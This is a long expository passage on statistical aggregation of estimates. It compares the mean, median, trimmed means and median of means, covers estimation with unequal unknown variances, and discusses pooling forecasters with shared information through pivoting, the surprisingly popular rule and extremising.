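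Suppose nine valuers estimate a company's worth at 231, 262, 244, 248, 255, 239, 270, 251 and 226 million pounds, and a clerk misplaces the decimal point in the fourth figure and records 2480. Besides the mean and the median, the user could try a trimmed mean, which here drops the lowest and highest figures and averages the other seven. Another option is the median of means, which splits the list into groups (here three groups of three, in order of arrival), averages each group and takes the median of the averages.

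| Rule | With 248 | With 2480 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 247.3 | 495.3 |
| Median | 248 | 251 |
| Trimmed mean | 247.1 | 250.3 |
| Median of means | 247.3 | 249.0 |

The slip doubles the mean and moves the other pooled figures by 2 or 3 million. A second slip of the same kind would ruin the trimmed mean, which drops only the highest estimate, and would ruin the median of means if it fell in a different group from the first. The median would withstand four slips out of nine. The breakdown point is the share of estimates that can be wildly wrong before the pooled figure can be too. Han, Shetty and Shkrob (2026) note in *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* that the median has the best possible breakdown point, one half.

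### What the median costs and what it gains

The median's standard error follows from a count. Of $n$ independent estimates whose distribution has its median at θ, about half fall below θ, and the number that do has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. Write $f(\theta)$ for the density of the estimates at θ, so that a short interval of length $x$ around θ holds about $n f(\theta) x$ of them. To make up for a surplus of $\sqrt n/2$ estimates on one side, the median has to move by $\sqrt n/2$ divided by $n f(\theta)$, which gives

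$$\text{standard error of the median} \approx \frac{1}{2 f(\theta)\sqrt n}$$

For normal errors, $f(\theta) = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, and the median's standard error is $1.25\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. Its variance is $\pi/2$ times that of the mean, so its efficiency relative to the mean is $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent, and a median of 100 estimates is about as accurate as a mean of 64. The buyer who needed 62 valuations to get within 5 per cent with the mean would need about 97 with the median.

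The median does better than the mean when large errors are common. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails are so thick that it has neither a variance nor a mean. With a scale of 1, half of all Cauchy errors are larger than 1 in absolute value, one in 16 is larger than 10, and one in 157 is larger than 100. The average of $n$ independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging a million such estimates is no better than picking one at random. (The characteristic function of one error is $e^{-|t|}$, and that of the average is $(e^{-|t|/n})^n = e^{-|t|}$.) Roughly, the largest of $n$ errors is of order $n$, so dividing the total by $n$ still leaves an error of order 1. The Cauchy density at the centre is $1/\pi$, so the median's standard error is $\pi/(2\sqrt n)$, or about 0.16 for 100 estimates and 0.016 for 10,000.

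Trimming is a compromise. The table gives $n$ times the variance of the pooled estimate for large $n$, when a typical estimate has a standard error (or Cauchy scale) of 1. The trimmed mean drops the top and bottom 10 per cent of estimates.

| Errors | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| Normal, but one in ten has three times the standard error | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
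| Cauchy | infinite | 4.77 | 2.47 |

Trimming makes the combined estimate 6 per cent less accurate when the errors are clean, but more accurate than both the mean and the median when a few estimates are poor.

Medians and trimmed means can converge to the wrong value when errors are lopsided. If four valuers in five are 10 million too low and the fifth is 40 million too high, the errors average zero, but the median converges to a figure 10 million too low. The median of means avoids this if the groups are large, because group averages are nearly symmetric around the true value. When errors are lopsided but symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier example where the ordinary mean ended up 27 per cent too high, the median converges to θ. Taking logarithms first makes no difference, because the median depends only on the order of the estimates.

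The median of means also makes large errors provably rare. Divide $n$ unbiased estimates with error variance $\sigma^2$ into $k$ equal groups. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average is within $2\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$ of θ with probability at least 3/4. The median of the averages can miss by more than that only if at least half the groups do, which has probability at most $e^{-k/8}$. With 111 groups, the chance of an error above $21.1\sigma/\sqrt n$ is less than one in a million. For the simple average, the error bound that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees with the same confidence is $1000\sigma/\sqrt n$. With Cauchy errors, grouping is harmful because each group average is no more accurate than a single estimate.

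### A fixed share of corrupted estimates

Suppose one estimate in ten is corrupted, however many the user collects, and all the corrupted ones are far too high. The other estimates are normal with standard error $\sigma$. The mean can then be wrong by any amount. The median settles at the point below which 55.6 per cent of the good estimates lie, which is $0.14\sigma$ too high. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates, which removes all the corrupted ones but also the lowest good ones, so it ends up $0.21\sigma$ too high. If slightly more than a tenth were corrupted, its error would have no limit. If the corrupted estimates are scattered at random, most groups of seven contain at least one, so the median of means can also be wrong by any amount. With groups of six, its error is about $0.64\sigma$.

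More estimates do not reduce these errors, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the median. Suppose the good valuations have a standard error of 20 million. A company worth 250 million and one worth 255.6 million can produce identical distributions of valuations if the corrupted tenth fills in the difference between the two bell curves. The two cases are then impossible to tell apart, so any rule must be wrong by at least 2.8 million in one of them. This is $0.14\sigma$, the same as the median's error.

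### When independent judges make the median converge

Dietrich and List's Theorem 4 is the earlier result that the median of a large group of competent judges is almost certain to be exactly right. It assumes that the judges err independently and are equally able, and that each is less than 50% likely to overestimate and less than 50% likely to underestimate. The theorem extends Morreau's result on grades, from *Democracy without Enlightenment*, to any number of questions at once.

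The median converges quickly. If each judge overestimates with probability $q < \frac12$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that at least half of $n$ judges overestimate by $e^{-2n(1/2-q)^2}$. If each judge is too low 40 per cent of the time and too high 40 per cent of the time, the median of 300 judges is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem is also relevant to estimating a product. The three experts on GDP have median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but their median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance of such a mismatch goes to zero as the group grows, because each median tends to the true value, and true GDP is the true output per worker times the true number of workers.

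The competence condition is stronger than it looks. Write $J$ for a judge's estimate. Every estimate is at most θ or at least θ, and an exact hit is both, so

$$P(J\le\theta) + P(J\ge\theta) = 1 + P(J=\theta)$$

If both probabilities on the left exceed one half, their sum exceeds one, so the judge must have a positive chance of being exactly right. That is reasonable for estimates in grades or whole pounds but impossible on a continuous scale, where any exact value has probability zero.

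For continuous estimates, the natural replacement allows a margin. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a judge's estimate is at most $x$. The median of independent judges converges to θ if, for every positive margin $m$,

$$F(\theta-m) < \tfrac12 < F(\theta+m)$$

By the same inequality, the chance of a miss larger than $m$ falls exponentially with $n$. In practice, the number of judges needed depends heavily on the margin. Suppose judges of the ox have unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 61.9 lb and round to whole pounds. They satisfy Dietrich and List's condition because each has a 0.6 per cent chance of being exactly right, but about 92,000 judges are needed for a 95 per cent chance that the median is right to the pound. About 900 are enough for the same chance that it is within 5 lb.

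If judges lean one way, the condition fails and the median converges to the wrong value. Kilinc (2025), in *A skewed jury theorem*, replaces the median with another quantile, such as the first quartile, and observes that this sometimes gives more weight to a minority opinion. As Dietrich and List summarise the result, the two probabilities need not both exceed one half, provided that their sum exceeds one. By the equation above, the sum exceeds one if an estimate has a positive chance of being exactly right. The correct quantile $p$ lies between the chance that an estimate is below θ and the chance that it is at or below θ. For continuous estimates, $p = F(\theta)$.

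The user cannot determine $p$ from the current estimates and has to estimate it from questions with known answers. If 35 per cent of valuers' estimates are too low and the user assumes 30 per cent, the pooled figure converges to a value $0.14\sigma$ below the truth, and adding valuers does not reduce this error.

### A common value with unknown, unequal variances

In the cases so far, most estimates were of similar quality, but a large crowd may have a few good sources hidden among many poor ones. The standard model has $n$ independent, unbiased, normal estimates of θ, where estimate $i$ has its own unknown standard error $\sigma_i$. If the standard errors were known, inverse-variance weights would give the combined estimate a standard error of $1/\sqrt{\sum 1/\sigma_i^2}$.

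The standard errors cannot be estimated reliably from the data, because there are $n+1$ unknowns (θ and the $n$ standard errors) and only $n$ estimates. Maximum likelihood also fails, because the likelihood grows without bound when θ equals any one estimate and that estimate's standard error approaches zero.

To compare rules, Liang and Yuan (2020), in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model*, assume that at least $m$ of the $n$ standard errors are at most 1, but nobody knows which, and that the others can be anything. This is a milder problem than corruption because an opponent could choose how noisy each source is but not its errors. The noisy estimates are equally likely to fall on either side of θ, so convergence is possible even if the share of good estimates shrinks to zero.

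The median is accurate only if $m$ is well above $\sqrt n$. If the poor estimates are almost worthless, about half fall on each side of θ, with a random surplus of order $\sqrt n$ on one side. Only the good estimates can offset this surplus, and there are about $0.4m$ of them per unit of length near θ, so the median's error is of order $\sqrt n/m$. Liang and Yuan proved that a common heuristic does about equally well. It moves every estimate outside an interval to the interval's nearest edge, averages all the estimates, recenters the interval on that average and, after enough repetitions, halves the interval's width.

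Another approach is to find where the estimates are most crowded. The modal interval estimator slides a window of fixed width along the line and returns the centre of the position that contains the most estimates. This works when only a few sources are good, but it is less accurate than the mean when all are good. Moving the window a small distance $\Delta$ away from θ loses only about $n\Delta^2$ estimates, while chance differences between the two counts are of order $\sqrt{n\Delta}$, so the error is of order $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the mean. With a million equally good estimates, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

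*Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) combines the two ideas. Its estimator uses the median to limit the search to the middle of the list, then takes the centre of the shortest interval that holds a set number of estimates, of the order of $\log n$. It requires only that each error distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so it allows Cauchy errors.

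### Finding balance

Compton and Valiant (2023), in *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*, improved on all these rules by comparing the number of estimates in the two halves of a window. If the window is centered on the true value, the halves should hold about equally many estimates. If it is slightly off-center, the half nearer the true value should hold more. This imbalance is proportional to the offset $\Delta$, while the modal interval's signal is proportional to $\Delta^2$, so the method can detect much smaller errors.

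The method runs as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value $c$, a window width $w$ and a shift $\Delta$.
2. Move to $c+\Delta$ and count the estimates within $w$ on the left and within $w$ on the right. Write $T$ for the total. The test requires the left count to exceed the right by more than $\sqrt{C\,T\ln n}$, where the constant $C$ sets how cautious the test is. It also requires $T$ to be at least $C\ln n$.
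3. Move to $c-\Delta$ and apply the same test with left and right swapped.
4. If $c$ passes both tests, conclude that θ lies between $c-\Delta$ and $c+\Delta$.
5. Repeat with many widths, shifts and candidates, keep the values that lie in all the resulting intervals, and return any one of them.

The algorithm chooses the widths and shifts without knowing the scale of the errors. It measures the shortest interval that contains 2 estimates, then 4, then 8 and so on, and tries those lengths multiplied by powers of two. It also tries an infinite width, which turns the test into a version of the median. The number of combinations grows only as a power of $\log n$, so the method takes little longer than sorting the list.

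A candidate too far from θ seldom passes. Suppose $c$ is more than $\Delta$ above θ. Then $c-\Delta$ is also above θ, and every estimate in the window is at least as likely to fall in the left half as in the right. The right half can then contain more estimates only by chance, just as heads can outnumber tails in $T$ tosses of a coin that is fair or biased toward tails. A lead of $\sqrt{C\,T\ln n}$ is $\sqrt{C\ln n}$ standard deviations, and its probability is at most $2n^{-C/2}$.

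For example, take a million estimates, of which 1,000 have a standard error of 1 and the rest are spread evenly over a range of 100,000 around θ, about ten per unit. Let $c=\theta$, $w=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$. On average, about 645 estimates fall within $w$ to the left of $c+\Delta$ and about 322 within $w$ to the right. The difference of 323 exceeds the threshold of 231 for $C=4$. The other side passes by symmetry, so the test places θ within 0.5 of $c$. A candidate 100 units away fails because it has only about 20 estimates on each side, fewer in total than the test requires. The median misses θ by more than 2 about a third of the time and by more than 10 nearly a quarter of the time, because the random surplus of poor estimates on one side can outnumber all the good ones.

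Compton and Valiant's Theorem 1.1 gives the accuracy in general. With probability at least $1-1/n^{\delta}$, for any constant $\delta$ chosen beforehand, the error is at most

$$\left(\frac{n}{m^4}\right)^{1/2}\ \text{if } C'\ln n\le m\le n^{1/4}, \qquad \left(\frac{n}{m^4}\right)^{1/6}\ \text{if } n^{1/4}\le m\le n$$

up to factors that are powers of $\log n$, where the constant $C'$ depends on $\delta$. The estimate therefore converges to θ once $m$ is well above $n^{1/4}$. With $10^8$ estimates, this means (ignoring constants and logarithms) more than 100 good ones, compared with 10,000 for the median.

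The exponent 1/6 comes from the worst possible noise. Suppose all the poor estimates have the same standard error $s$. Near θ there are about $n/s$ of them per unit of length, so a window of width 1 has an error of about $\sqrt{n/s}/m$, which falls as $s$ grows. The infinite window also uses the poor estimates, and its error of about $s/\sqrt n$ rises with $s$ until the good estimates limit it. Balance finding gets the smaller of the two errors without knowing $s$. This smaller error is largest when the two are equal, at $s = (n/m)^{2/3}$, where both are about $(n/m^4)^{1/6}$.

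The table shows this for $10^8$ estimates of which $10^4$ are good, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Standard error of the poor estimates | Median | Window of width 1 | Variances known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The worst error is about 0.05 for balance finding and typically about 1 for the median, although with unlimited noise the median again misses the good estimates altogether about a third of the time. The worst error would be 0.01 if the variances were known. The problem is hardest when the poor estimates are moderately bad. With a standard error of 500, enough of them fall near θ to hide the good ones, but they are too noisy to be much use themselves.

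The neglected factors are large in small samples. With 50 equally good estimates, an infinite window and $C=4$, the threshold is 28, or a split of 39 to 11. Producing that split takes a shift of about 0.77 standard errors of a single estimate, whereas the usual 95 per cent interval extends only 0.28 such standard errors on either side of the mean.

### Lower bounds and later results

Compton and Valiant's method matches earlier lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve much on these rates. Liang and Yuan had proved that every estimator has an expected error of at least the order of $(n/m^4)^{1/2}$ on some problems with $m$ up to $n^{1/4}$, and at least the order of $(n/m^4)^{1/6}$ on some problems with $m$ between $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1-\epsilon}$, for any small $\epsilon>0$. In the second range, not knowing which estimates are good multiplies the error by about $(n/m)^{1/6}$,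 which is 4.6 in the example.

Han and colleagues reached the same rates with a simpler principle. They treat the standard errors as random draws from one unknown distribution. For each candidate θ, they find the distribution that makes the observed estimates most probable, and return the candidate with the highest resulting probability. Their error bound is close to the error an estimator could achieve if it knew the full list of standard errors but not which estimate each belonged to. In 150 simulations per setting, with $n^{1/3}$ or $n^{1/2}$ good estimates, the method was more accurate than both the median and Liang and Yuan's rule. The theory assumes known limits on the standard errors, but the method worked without them in the simulations. The search can get stuck at a value that is only locally best, and no proof yet rules this out.

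Asking each source for two numbers almost removes the penalty for not knowing the variances. Compton and Valiant consider sources that estimate two separate quantities, with the same unknown standard error for both. A source whose first answer is far from a candidate value is probably poor, so the algorithm discards it and runs the balance test on the second answers of the rest. A source with standard error $s$ then interferes with a test at scale 1 with probability about $1/s^2$, compared with $1/s$ when each source gives one answer. Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting error equals the known-variance error computed without the single best source.

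This depends on each source being equally reliable on every quantity. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions*, drop that assumption, so a source can be good on some quantities and useless on others, as long as $m$ sources are good on all of them. For $D$ quantities, the total error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}} + \left(\text{the error for one quantity}\right)$$

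up to logarithmic factors, if $m$ is somewhat larger than $D$. With the $10^8$ sources above and 100 quantities, this is about 0.15, whereas pooling each quantity separately gives about 0.5. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate and tends to discard points far from it. It then finds the directions in which the remaining points vary little, averages there, and repeats the process on the other directions. The bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

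*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still lists extending Han and colleagues' approach to many dimensions as unsolved. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (Compton and Schramm, 2026) extends balance finding to linear regression, where each source reports an outcome that depends on $d$ unknown coefficients. Its algorithm recovers the coefficients when the number of good observations, $m$, is well above $d^{3/4}n^{1/4}$, whereas earlier methods needed about $\sqrt n$ when there were only a few coefficients. Compton and Schramm conjecture that no fast algorithm works with many fewer than $d^{3/4}n^{1/4}$ good observations, even when $d+1$ noiseless ones would in principle be enough.

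### Choosing a rule

With fewer than about twenty estimates, the user should read them all first. If one is 2480 and the others are near 250, the user should phone the valuer, because a corrected figure is more useful than any robust rule. If nobody can check, dropping the highest and lowest estimates (the two highest and two lowest if there are fifteen or more) protects against one or two mistakes and loses little precision. When a larger share may be wrong, the median is safer.

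With about twenty to a few thousand estimates, the share trimmed from each end should exceed the largest share that could plausibly be bad. Trimming a quarter from each end raises the variance by about 20 per cent when the errors are normal. If more than a quarter would need trimming, the median is better, and it is also harder for a source with a stake in the result to manipulate. The median of means makes sense mainly when errors are lopsided but average zero, and it needs more than twice as many groups as there could be corrupted estimates. If past questions show that the sources lean one way, the user can move to the matching quantile, but any error in that quantile will remain.

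When there are tens of thousands of estimates or more and most may be nearly worthless, the median is adequate if the number of good estimates is many times $\sqrt n$. If there may be fewer, Han and colleagues' estimator or balance finding can be far more accurate, provided that the poor estimates are noisy and not biased. For a pool of any size, the user should choose a rule before seeing the result from each, because in the example with the misplaced decimal point, the choice of rule changed the company's estimated value from 249 to 495 million.

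## Combining forecasters who hold different information

The median, the trimmed mean and balance finding all treat the spread of the estimates as error. But two valuers can also disagree because one has read the company's leases and the other its order book, and the best pooled estimate would then use the information in both. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Partial Information Framework*, call this source of disagreement information diversity, as opposed to measurement error.

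Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, describes two doctors assessing the same patient, one from only an MRI scan and the other from only a blood test. Neither finds any sign of illness, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. The mean, the median and every trimmed mean of the two forecasts are 0.9, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident than that. How much more depends on how common good health is among such patients. Suppose the two tests err independently. If half of such patients are healthy, each result multiplies the odds of health by 9, giving 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. If 80 per cent are healthy, the odds start at 4 to 1 and each result multiplies them by 2.25, giving about 20 to 1, or 0.953.

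Both doctors are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the patients they give a 0.9 chance of being healthy are healthy. A numerical forecaster is calibrated if the true values average $x$ over all the occasions on which they forecast $x$. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, averages to the true value when that value is held fixed. The simple average converges to the truth when the estimates are unbiased, but usually not when they are only calibrated.

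### A common starting point

Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and everyone knows this. Each forecaster $i$ observes $X_i$, which is θ plus an independent error of variance 1. The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the best forecast is half the observation, $r_i = X_i/2$.

As forecasters accumulate, the average of these reports tends to θ/2. Nobody has made a mistake, but for any given θ every report is on average θ/2 too close to zero, and averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. The right answer adds the precisions, as before, and counts the prior once:

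$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum X_i}{n+1} = \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\bar r$$

For ten forecasters, the combined estimate is the average forecast times 20/11, so the weights sum to 20/11 rather than one. Requiring weights to sum to one suits unbiased estimates, but here it keeps the average from converging to the truth.

With $n$ forecasters, the simple average has a mean squared error of $1/4 + 1/(4n)$, and the corrected estimate has $1/(n+1)$. For ten forecasters, these errors are 0.275 and 0.091. As $n$ grows, the simple average's error approaches $1/4$, which the corrected estimate reaches with three forecasters.

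The correction is easy when the user knows the shared starting point. In the earlier example, valuations of 250 and 275 with standard errors of 30 and 40, combined with background knowledge of 200 give or take 60, gave 251. Suppose each valuer had already mixed in that background before reporting. Their reports would be 240 and 252, with a simple average of 246. Inverse-variance weighting gives 245, because it counts the background twice. Subtracting one copy of the background from the weighted sum, and its precision from the total precision, gives 251 again. With $n$ reports, the user subtracts $n-1$ copies.

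### Counting public facts too often

Often nobody has a record of the common information. Suppose instead that the forecasters have no prior knowledge, that all of them see one public signal $s$, and that each also sees a private signal $t_i$. All the signals are equally precise and err independently. Each forecaster reports $(s+t_i)/2$, so the average, $A$, tends to

$$A = \frac{s+\theta}{2}$$

With ten forecasters, the public signal should have a weight of 1/11, the same as each private signal. Averaging the reports gives it a weight of 1/2, because all ten reports contain it.

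The error that the public signal leaves in the average depends on how precise that signal is. If it is $m$ times as precise as a private signal, the error variance of a large crowd's average is $m/(m+1)^2$ times that of a private signal. This ratio is largest, at 0.25, when the two signals are equally precise, and falls to 0.16 when the public signal is four times as precise or a quarter as precise. Improving the public signal can therefore make the average worse even though every forecaster improves. Raising $m$ from 0.25 to 1 reduces each forecaster's error variance from 0.8 to 0.5 times that of a private signal, but increases the average's from 0.16 to 0.25.

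People seem to put less weight on their private information the more public information they see. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this among users of Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings, by tracking what users viewed before forecasting.

### Asking what the others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, work around the missing record by asking each forecaster for both an estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

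In the example above, a forecaster knows that the others have seen $s$ too but doesn't know their private signals. The best guess at those signals is the forecaster's own estimate of θ, so the guess at the others' average is half of $s$ plus half of that estimate, which is $\frac34 s + \frac14 t_i$. The average of these guesses, $B$, tends to $\frac34 s + \frac14\theta$. Then $A - B = (\theta - s)/4$, and since $A$ falls short of θ by $(\theta-s)/2$,

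$$\theta = A + 2(A-B) = 3A - 2B$$

If a company is worth 250 million and the public signal is 210 million, the average estimate $A$ is 230 million and the average guess about the others' estimates $B$ is 220 million. The formula then gives 690 − 440 = 250 million. The user doesn't need to see the public signal, because the gap between $A$ and $B$ reflects its influence. People expect others' estimates to be closer to the public figure than they are.

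Palley and Soll call the step away from $B$ pivoting. Its proper size depends on $q = pw$, where $p$ is the share of forecasters who have private information and $w$ is the weight they give it. For a large crowd, $A$ falls short of θ by $(1-q)(\theta-s)$, and $A-B$ is $q(1-q)(\theta-s)$, so adding $(A-B)/q$ to $A$ gives θ. In the example, $q$ is one half.

The user seldom knows $q$. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, uses a multiple of 1, giving $2A-B$. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, which the journal *Decision Analysis* printed in its June 2025 issue, recommends a multiple of 2 whatever the crowd. After a step of $\psi$ times $A-B$, the remaining error is

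$$(1-q)(1-\psi q)(\theta-s)$$

so the step improves on the simple average if $1-\psi q$ lies between −1 and 1. Since $q$ can be anywhere up to 1, this is certain only when $\psi$ is at most 2. Rilling proves this for large crowds whose members' mistakes average zero. The smaller step is the better one only if $q$ exceeds 2/3, which means that most people have private information and rely heavily on it.

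Rilling tested the rules on data from twelve earlier experiments, four of them by Palley and Soll. In three of those four, people estimated a biased coin's chance of heads after seeing some flips shown to everyone and others shown privately. In the fourth, they estimated the prices of pictured groceries. In a fifth experiment, from a later study, people estimated the calories in pictured food. The table gives each rule's typical error as a percentage of the simple average's error.

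| Task | Minimal pivot | Multiple of 2 | Best multiple in hindsight | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 71 | 70 | 1.5 | 66 |
| Coins, some have private flips | 84 | 73 | 2.9 | 70 |
| Coins, informed people all see the same extra flips | 92 | 92 | 1.5 | 91 |
| Calories | 95 | 91 | 5.7 | 84 |
| Grocery prices | 93 | 87 | 7.8 | 69 |

The multiple of 2 beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, and in ten of them the difference was significant by a fairly lenient test. It did badly in crowds of about five, because the formula triples any chance error in $A$ and doubles any chance error in $B$.

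The food results are less encouraging than they look, because even a multiple chosen using the true values leaves 84 per cent of the average's error on calories. Most of that error probably comes from a misjudgment that nearly everyone shares, and pivoting can remove a shared error only when some people privately know better and others don't expect them to.

Answers to the second question also contain errors. Palley and Soll found that people's estimates and their guesses about others both drifted towards 50 heads in 100, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most when the coin was nearly fair and least when it was strongly biased.

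Rilling also tested a rule called surprising overshoot, which uses the same two answers to choose a quantile. In the example, a forecaster's guess at the others' average exceeds $A$ exactly when the forecaster's own estimate exceeds θ. So if 16 per cent of the guesses are above the actual average, 16 per cent of the estimates are above the true value, and the user takes the 84th percentile of the estimates. Without this rule, the user would need questions with known answers to choose the quantile. The rule was the most accurate in the four experiments where the multiple of 2 was not.

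Palley and Satopää's *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023) instead weights the forecasters individually. According to Rilling, these weights would recover the best possible estimate if nobody misreported, but they are harder to estimate than a single pivot. The weights beat the minimal pivot in eleven of the twelve experiments.

### The surprisingly popular answer

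In 2017 Drazen Prelec and colleagues published a similar rule for questions with a fixed list of answers. As Nature Asia describes the method, respondents vote and also predict how everyone else will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the rule picks no, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

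Suppose that when a state's best-known city is its capital, 90 per cent of people say so, and that when it isn't, 60 per cent still say it is. If everyone knows these two figures but is unsure which case applies, they will all predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote is above these predictions when the right answer is yes and below them when it is no. The rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases, although the majority is wrong in the second. With enough voters, the rule is almost always right, even if the yes vote is only slightly higher when yes is right than when it is wrong.

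Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors overall than majority voting and 24.2 per cent fewer than votes weighted by confidence. The gain is much smaller than it should be in theory, presumably because real respondents don't know the two figures. The rule also needs a short list of possible answers, so it can't estimate a quantity such as the weight of an ox.

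### Why averages fall short

Pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule both require asking forecasters an extra question. Satopää proved that a weighted average of the original forecasts cannot make up for not asking one if the weights are nonnegative, sum to one and are fixed beforehand.

The proof for weighted averages is short. Measure every forecast from the prior mean, so that zero means "no news", and let $M = \sum w_j X_j$. Since the true values average $X_j$ whenever a calibrated forecaster says $X_j$, the average of $\theta X_j$ equals the average of $X_j^2$. Writing E for the average over many questions,

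$$E[\theta M] = \sum_j w_j E[X_j^2] = E[M^2] + \sum_j w_j E[(X_j-M)^2]$$

where the last step is Page's identity with the truth set to zero. If $M$ were calibrated too, $E[\theta M]$ would equal $E[M^2]$. It is larger whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, so the average is too timid, and the best multiple to apply to it is

$$k = \frac{E[\theta M]}{E[M^2]} = \frac{\text{average variance of the forecasts}}{\text{variance of their average}} > 1$$

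In the first example, the forecasts have a variance of 0.5 and the average of ten has a variance of 0.275, so the ratio is again 20/11. Neither variance involves θ, so a user with forecasts on many similar questions can estimate $k$ before any of the answers are known. But if some of the disagreement is noise, this $k$ is too large. Satopää warns that rules treating all variation as information also fit the errors.

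The same conclusion holds for the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule whose result lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever forecasters disagree. Suppose each forecaster can distinguish only finitely many situations. Then the ideal forecast, which uses everybody's information, has a highest possible value, $c$. Each individual forecast is an average of the ideal forecast over situations that the forecaster can't tell apart, so no individual forecast exceeds $c$. When the ideal forecast is $c$, the rule can therefore return $c$ only if every forecaster says $c$, which means they all know that the ideal forecast is $c$. Repeating the argument on the remaining situations, starting with the next-highest value, shows that the forecasters would have to agree in every situation for the rule to always match the ideal forecast.

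Satopää illustrates this with a die. One forecaster learns only whether it shows 1, another only whether it shows 6, and both forecast the chance of an even number. If the die shows neither 1 nor 6, they say 3/5 and 2/5, and the right answer is their average, 1/2. But if it shows 1, they say 0 and 2/5, and a good rule has to return 0, because the first forecaster knows the number is odd.

Satopää also disputes that averages go wrong by counting shared facts too often. Suppose a company's worth differs from the market's view by the sum of three independent surprises of equal variance, about a patent, a lawsuit and a merger. One analyst knows about the patent and the merger, and another about the lawsuit and the merger. The average of their forecasts of the difference correctly gives the merger full weight, but gives the patent and the lawsuit only half weight each. Multiplying the average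 by 4/3 minimizes the error variance, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.33 times the variance of one surprise. This overweights the merger, at 4/3, but brings the patent and the lawsuit closer to full weight, at 2/3 each.

The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the same error. The average in the second example is $\frac12 s + \frac12\theta$, which overweights $s$. It also equals $s + \frac12(\theta - s)$, which counts $s$ once and gives the private news half weight. Asking for the second number also solves Satopää's problem. Each analyst expects the other to report only the merger's effect, so the user can add the two forecasts and subtract that effect once.

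### Extremising

For probabilities, correcting a timid average means moving it away from the middle, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula turns an average probability $p$ into

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

with $a$ greater than 1. With $a = 2$, 0.7 becomes 0.84 and 0.9 becomes 0.988, the right answer for the two doctors when half of all such patients are healthy.

The formula assumes that forecasters started from 0.5. If an event has a base rate of 2 per cent and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 10 per cent, the event is about 38 per cent likely given their combined evidence. The formula gives 1.2 per cent, because it moves the forecast away from 0.5, towards zero, when the forecast should move up, away from the base rate.

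The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which collected probabilities from thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether Moody's would downgrade a major French bank by the end of 2012. Satopää reports that extremising the average, or moving it away from 0.5, significantly improved its squared error on the project's data. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that averages tend to put the chance of unlikely events too high. Atanasov et al. (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, found that a prediction market was more accurate than the simple mean of individual forecasts but less accurate than statistically adjusted forecasts from teams. The adjustment also favoured recent forecasts and forecasters with good records, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extremising.

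Satopää and colleagues estimated the overlap between forecasters' information. In their model, the variance of a calibrated forecast measures how much the forecaster knows, and the covariance of two forecasts measures how much knowledge the two forecasters share. With 100 forecasters, this means estimating 5,050 quantities. Standard methods can handle only about 45 forecasters, so the researchers developed their own. Their rule beat aggregators based on measurement error on the Good Judgment data and on 416 students' guesses of the weights of 20 people in pictures. The researchers take this as evidence that information matters more than noise. I find the weight-guessing result less convincing, because the students all saw the same pictures and the rule may have corrected some other common error.

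Extremising fails when forecasters share most of their facts. If both doctors had read the same scan, the correct forecast would be 0.9. A forecast of 0.988 would imply that one patient in 82 is ill, when the true figure is one in ten. The table shows how the error grows in the first example, with ten forecasters, if their observation errors are correlated.

| Correlation | Best multiple | Mean squared error, simple average | With 20/11 | With the best multiple |
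|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

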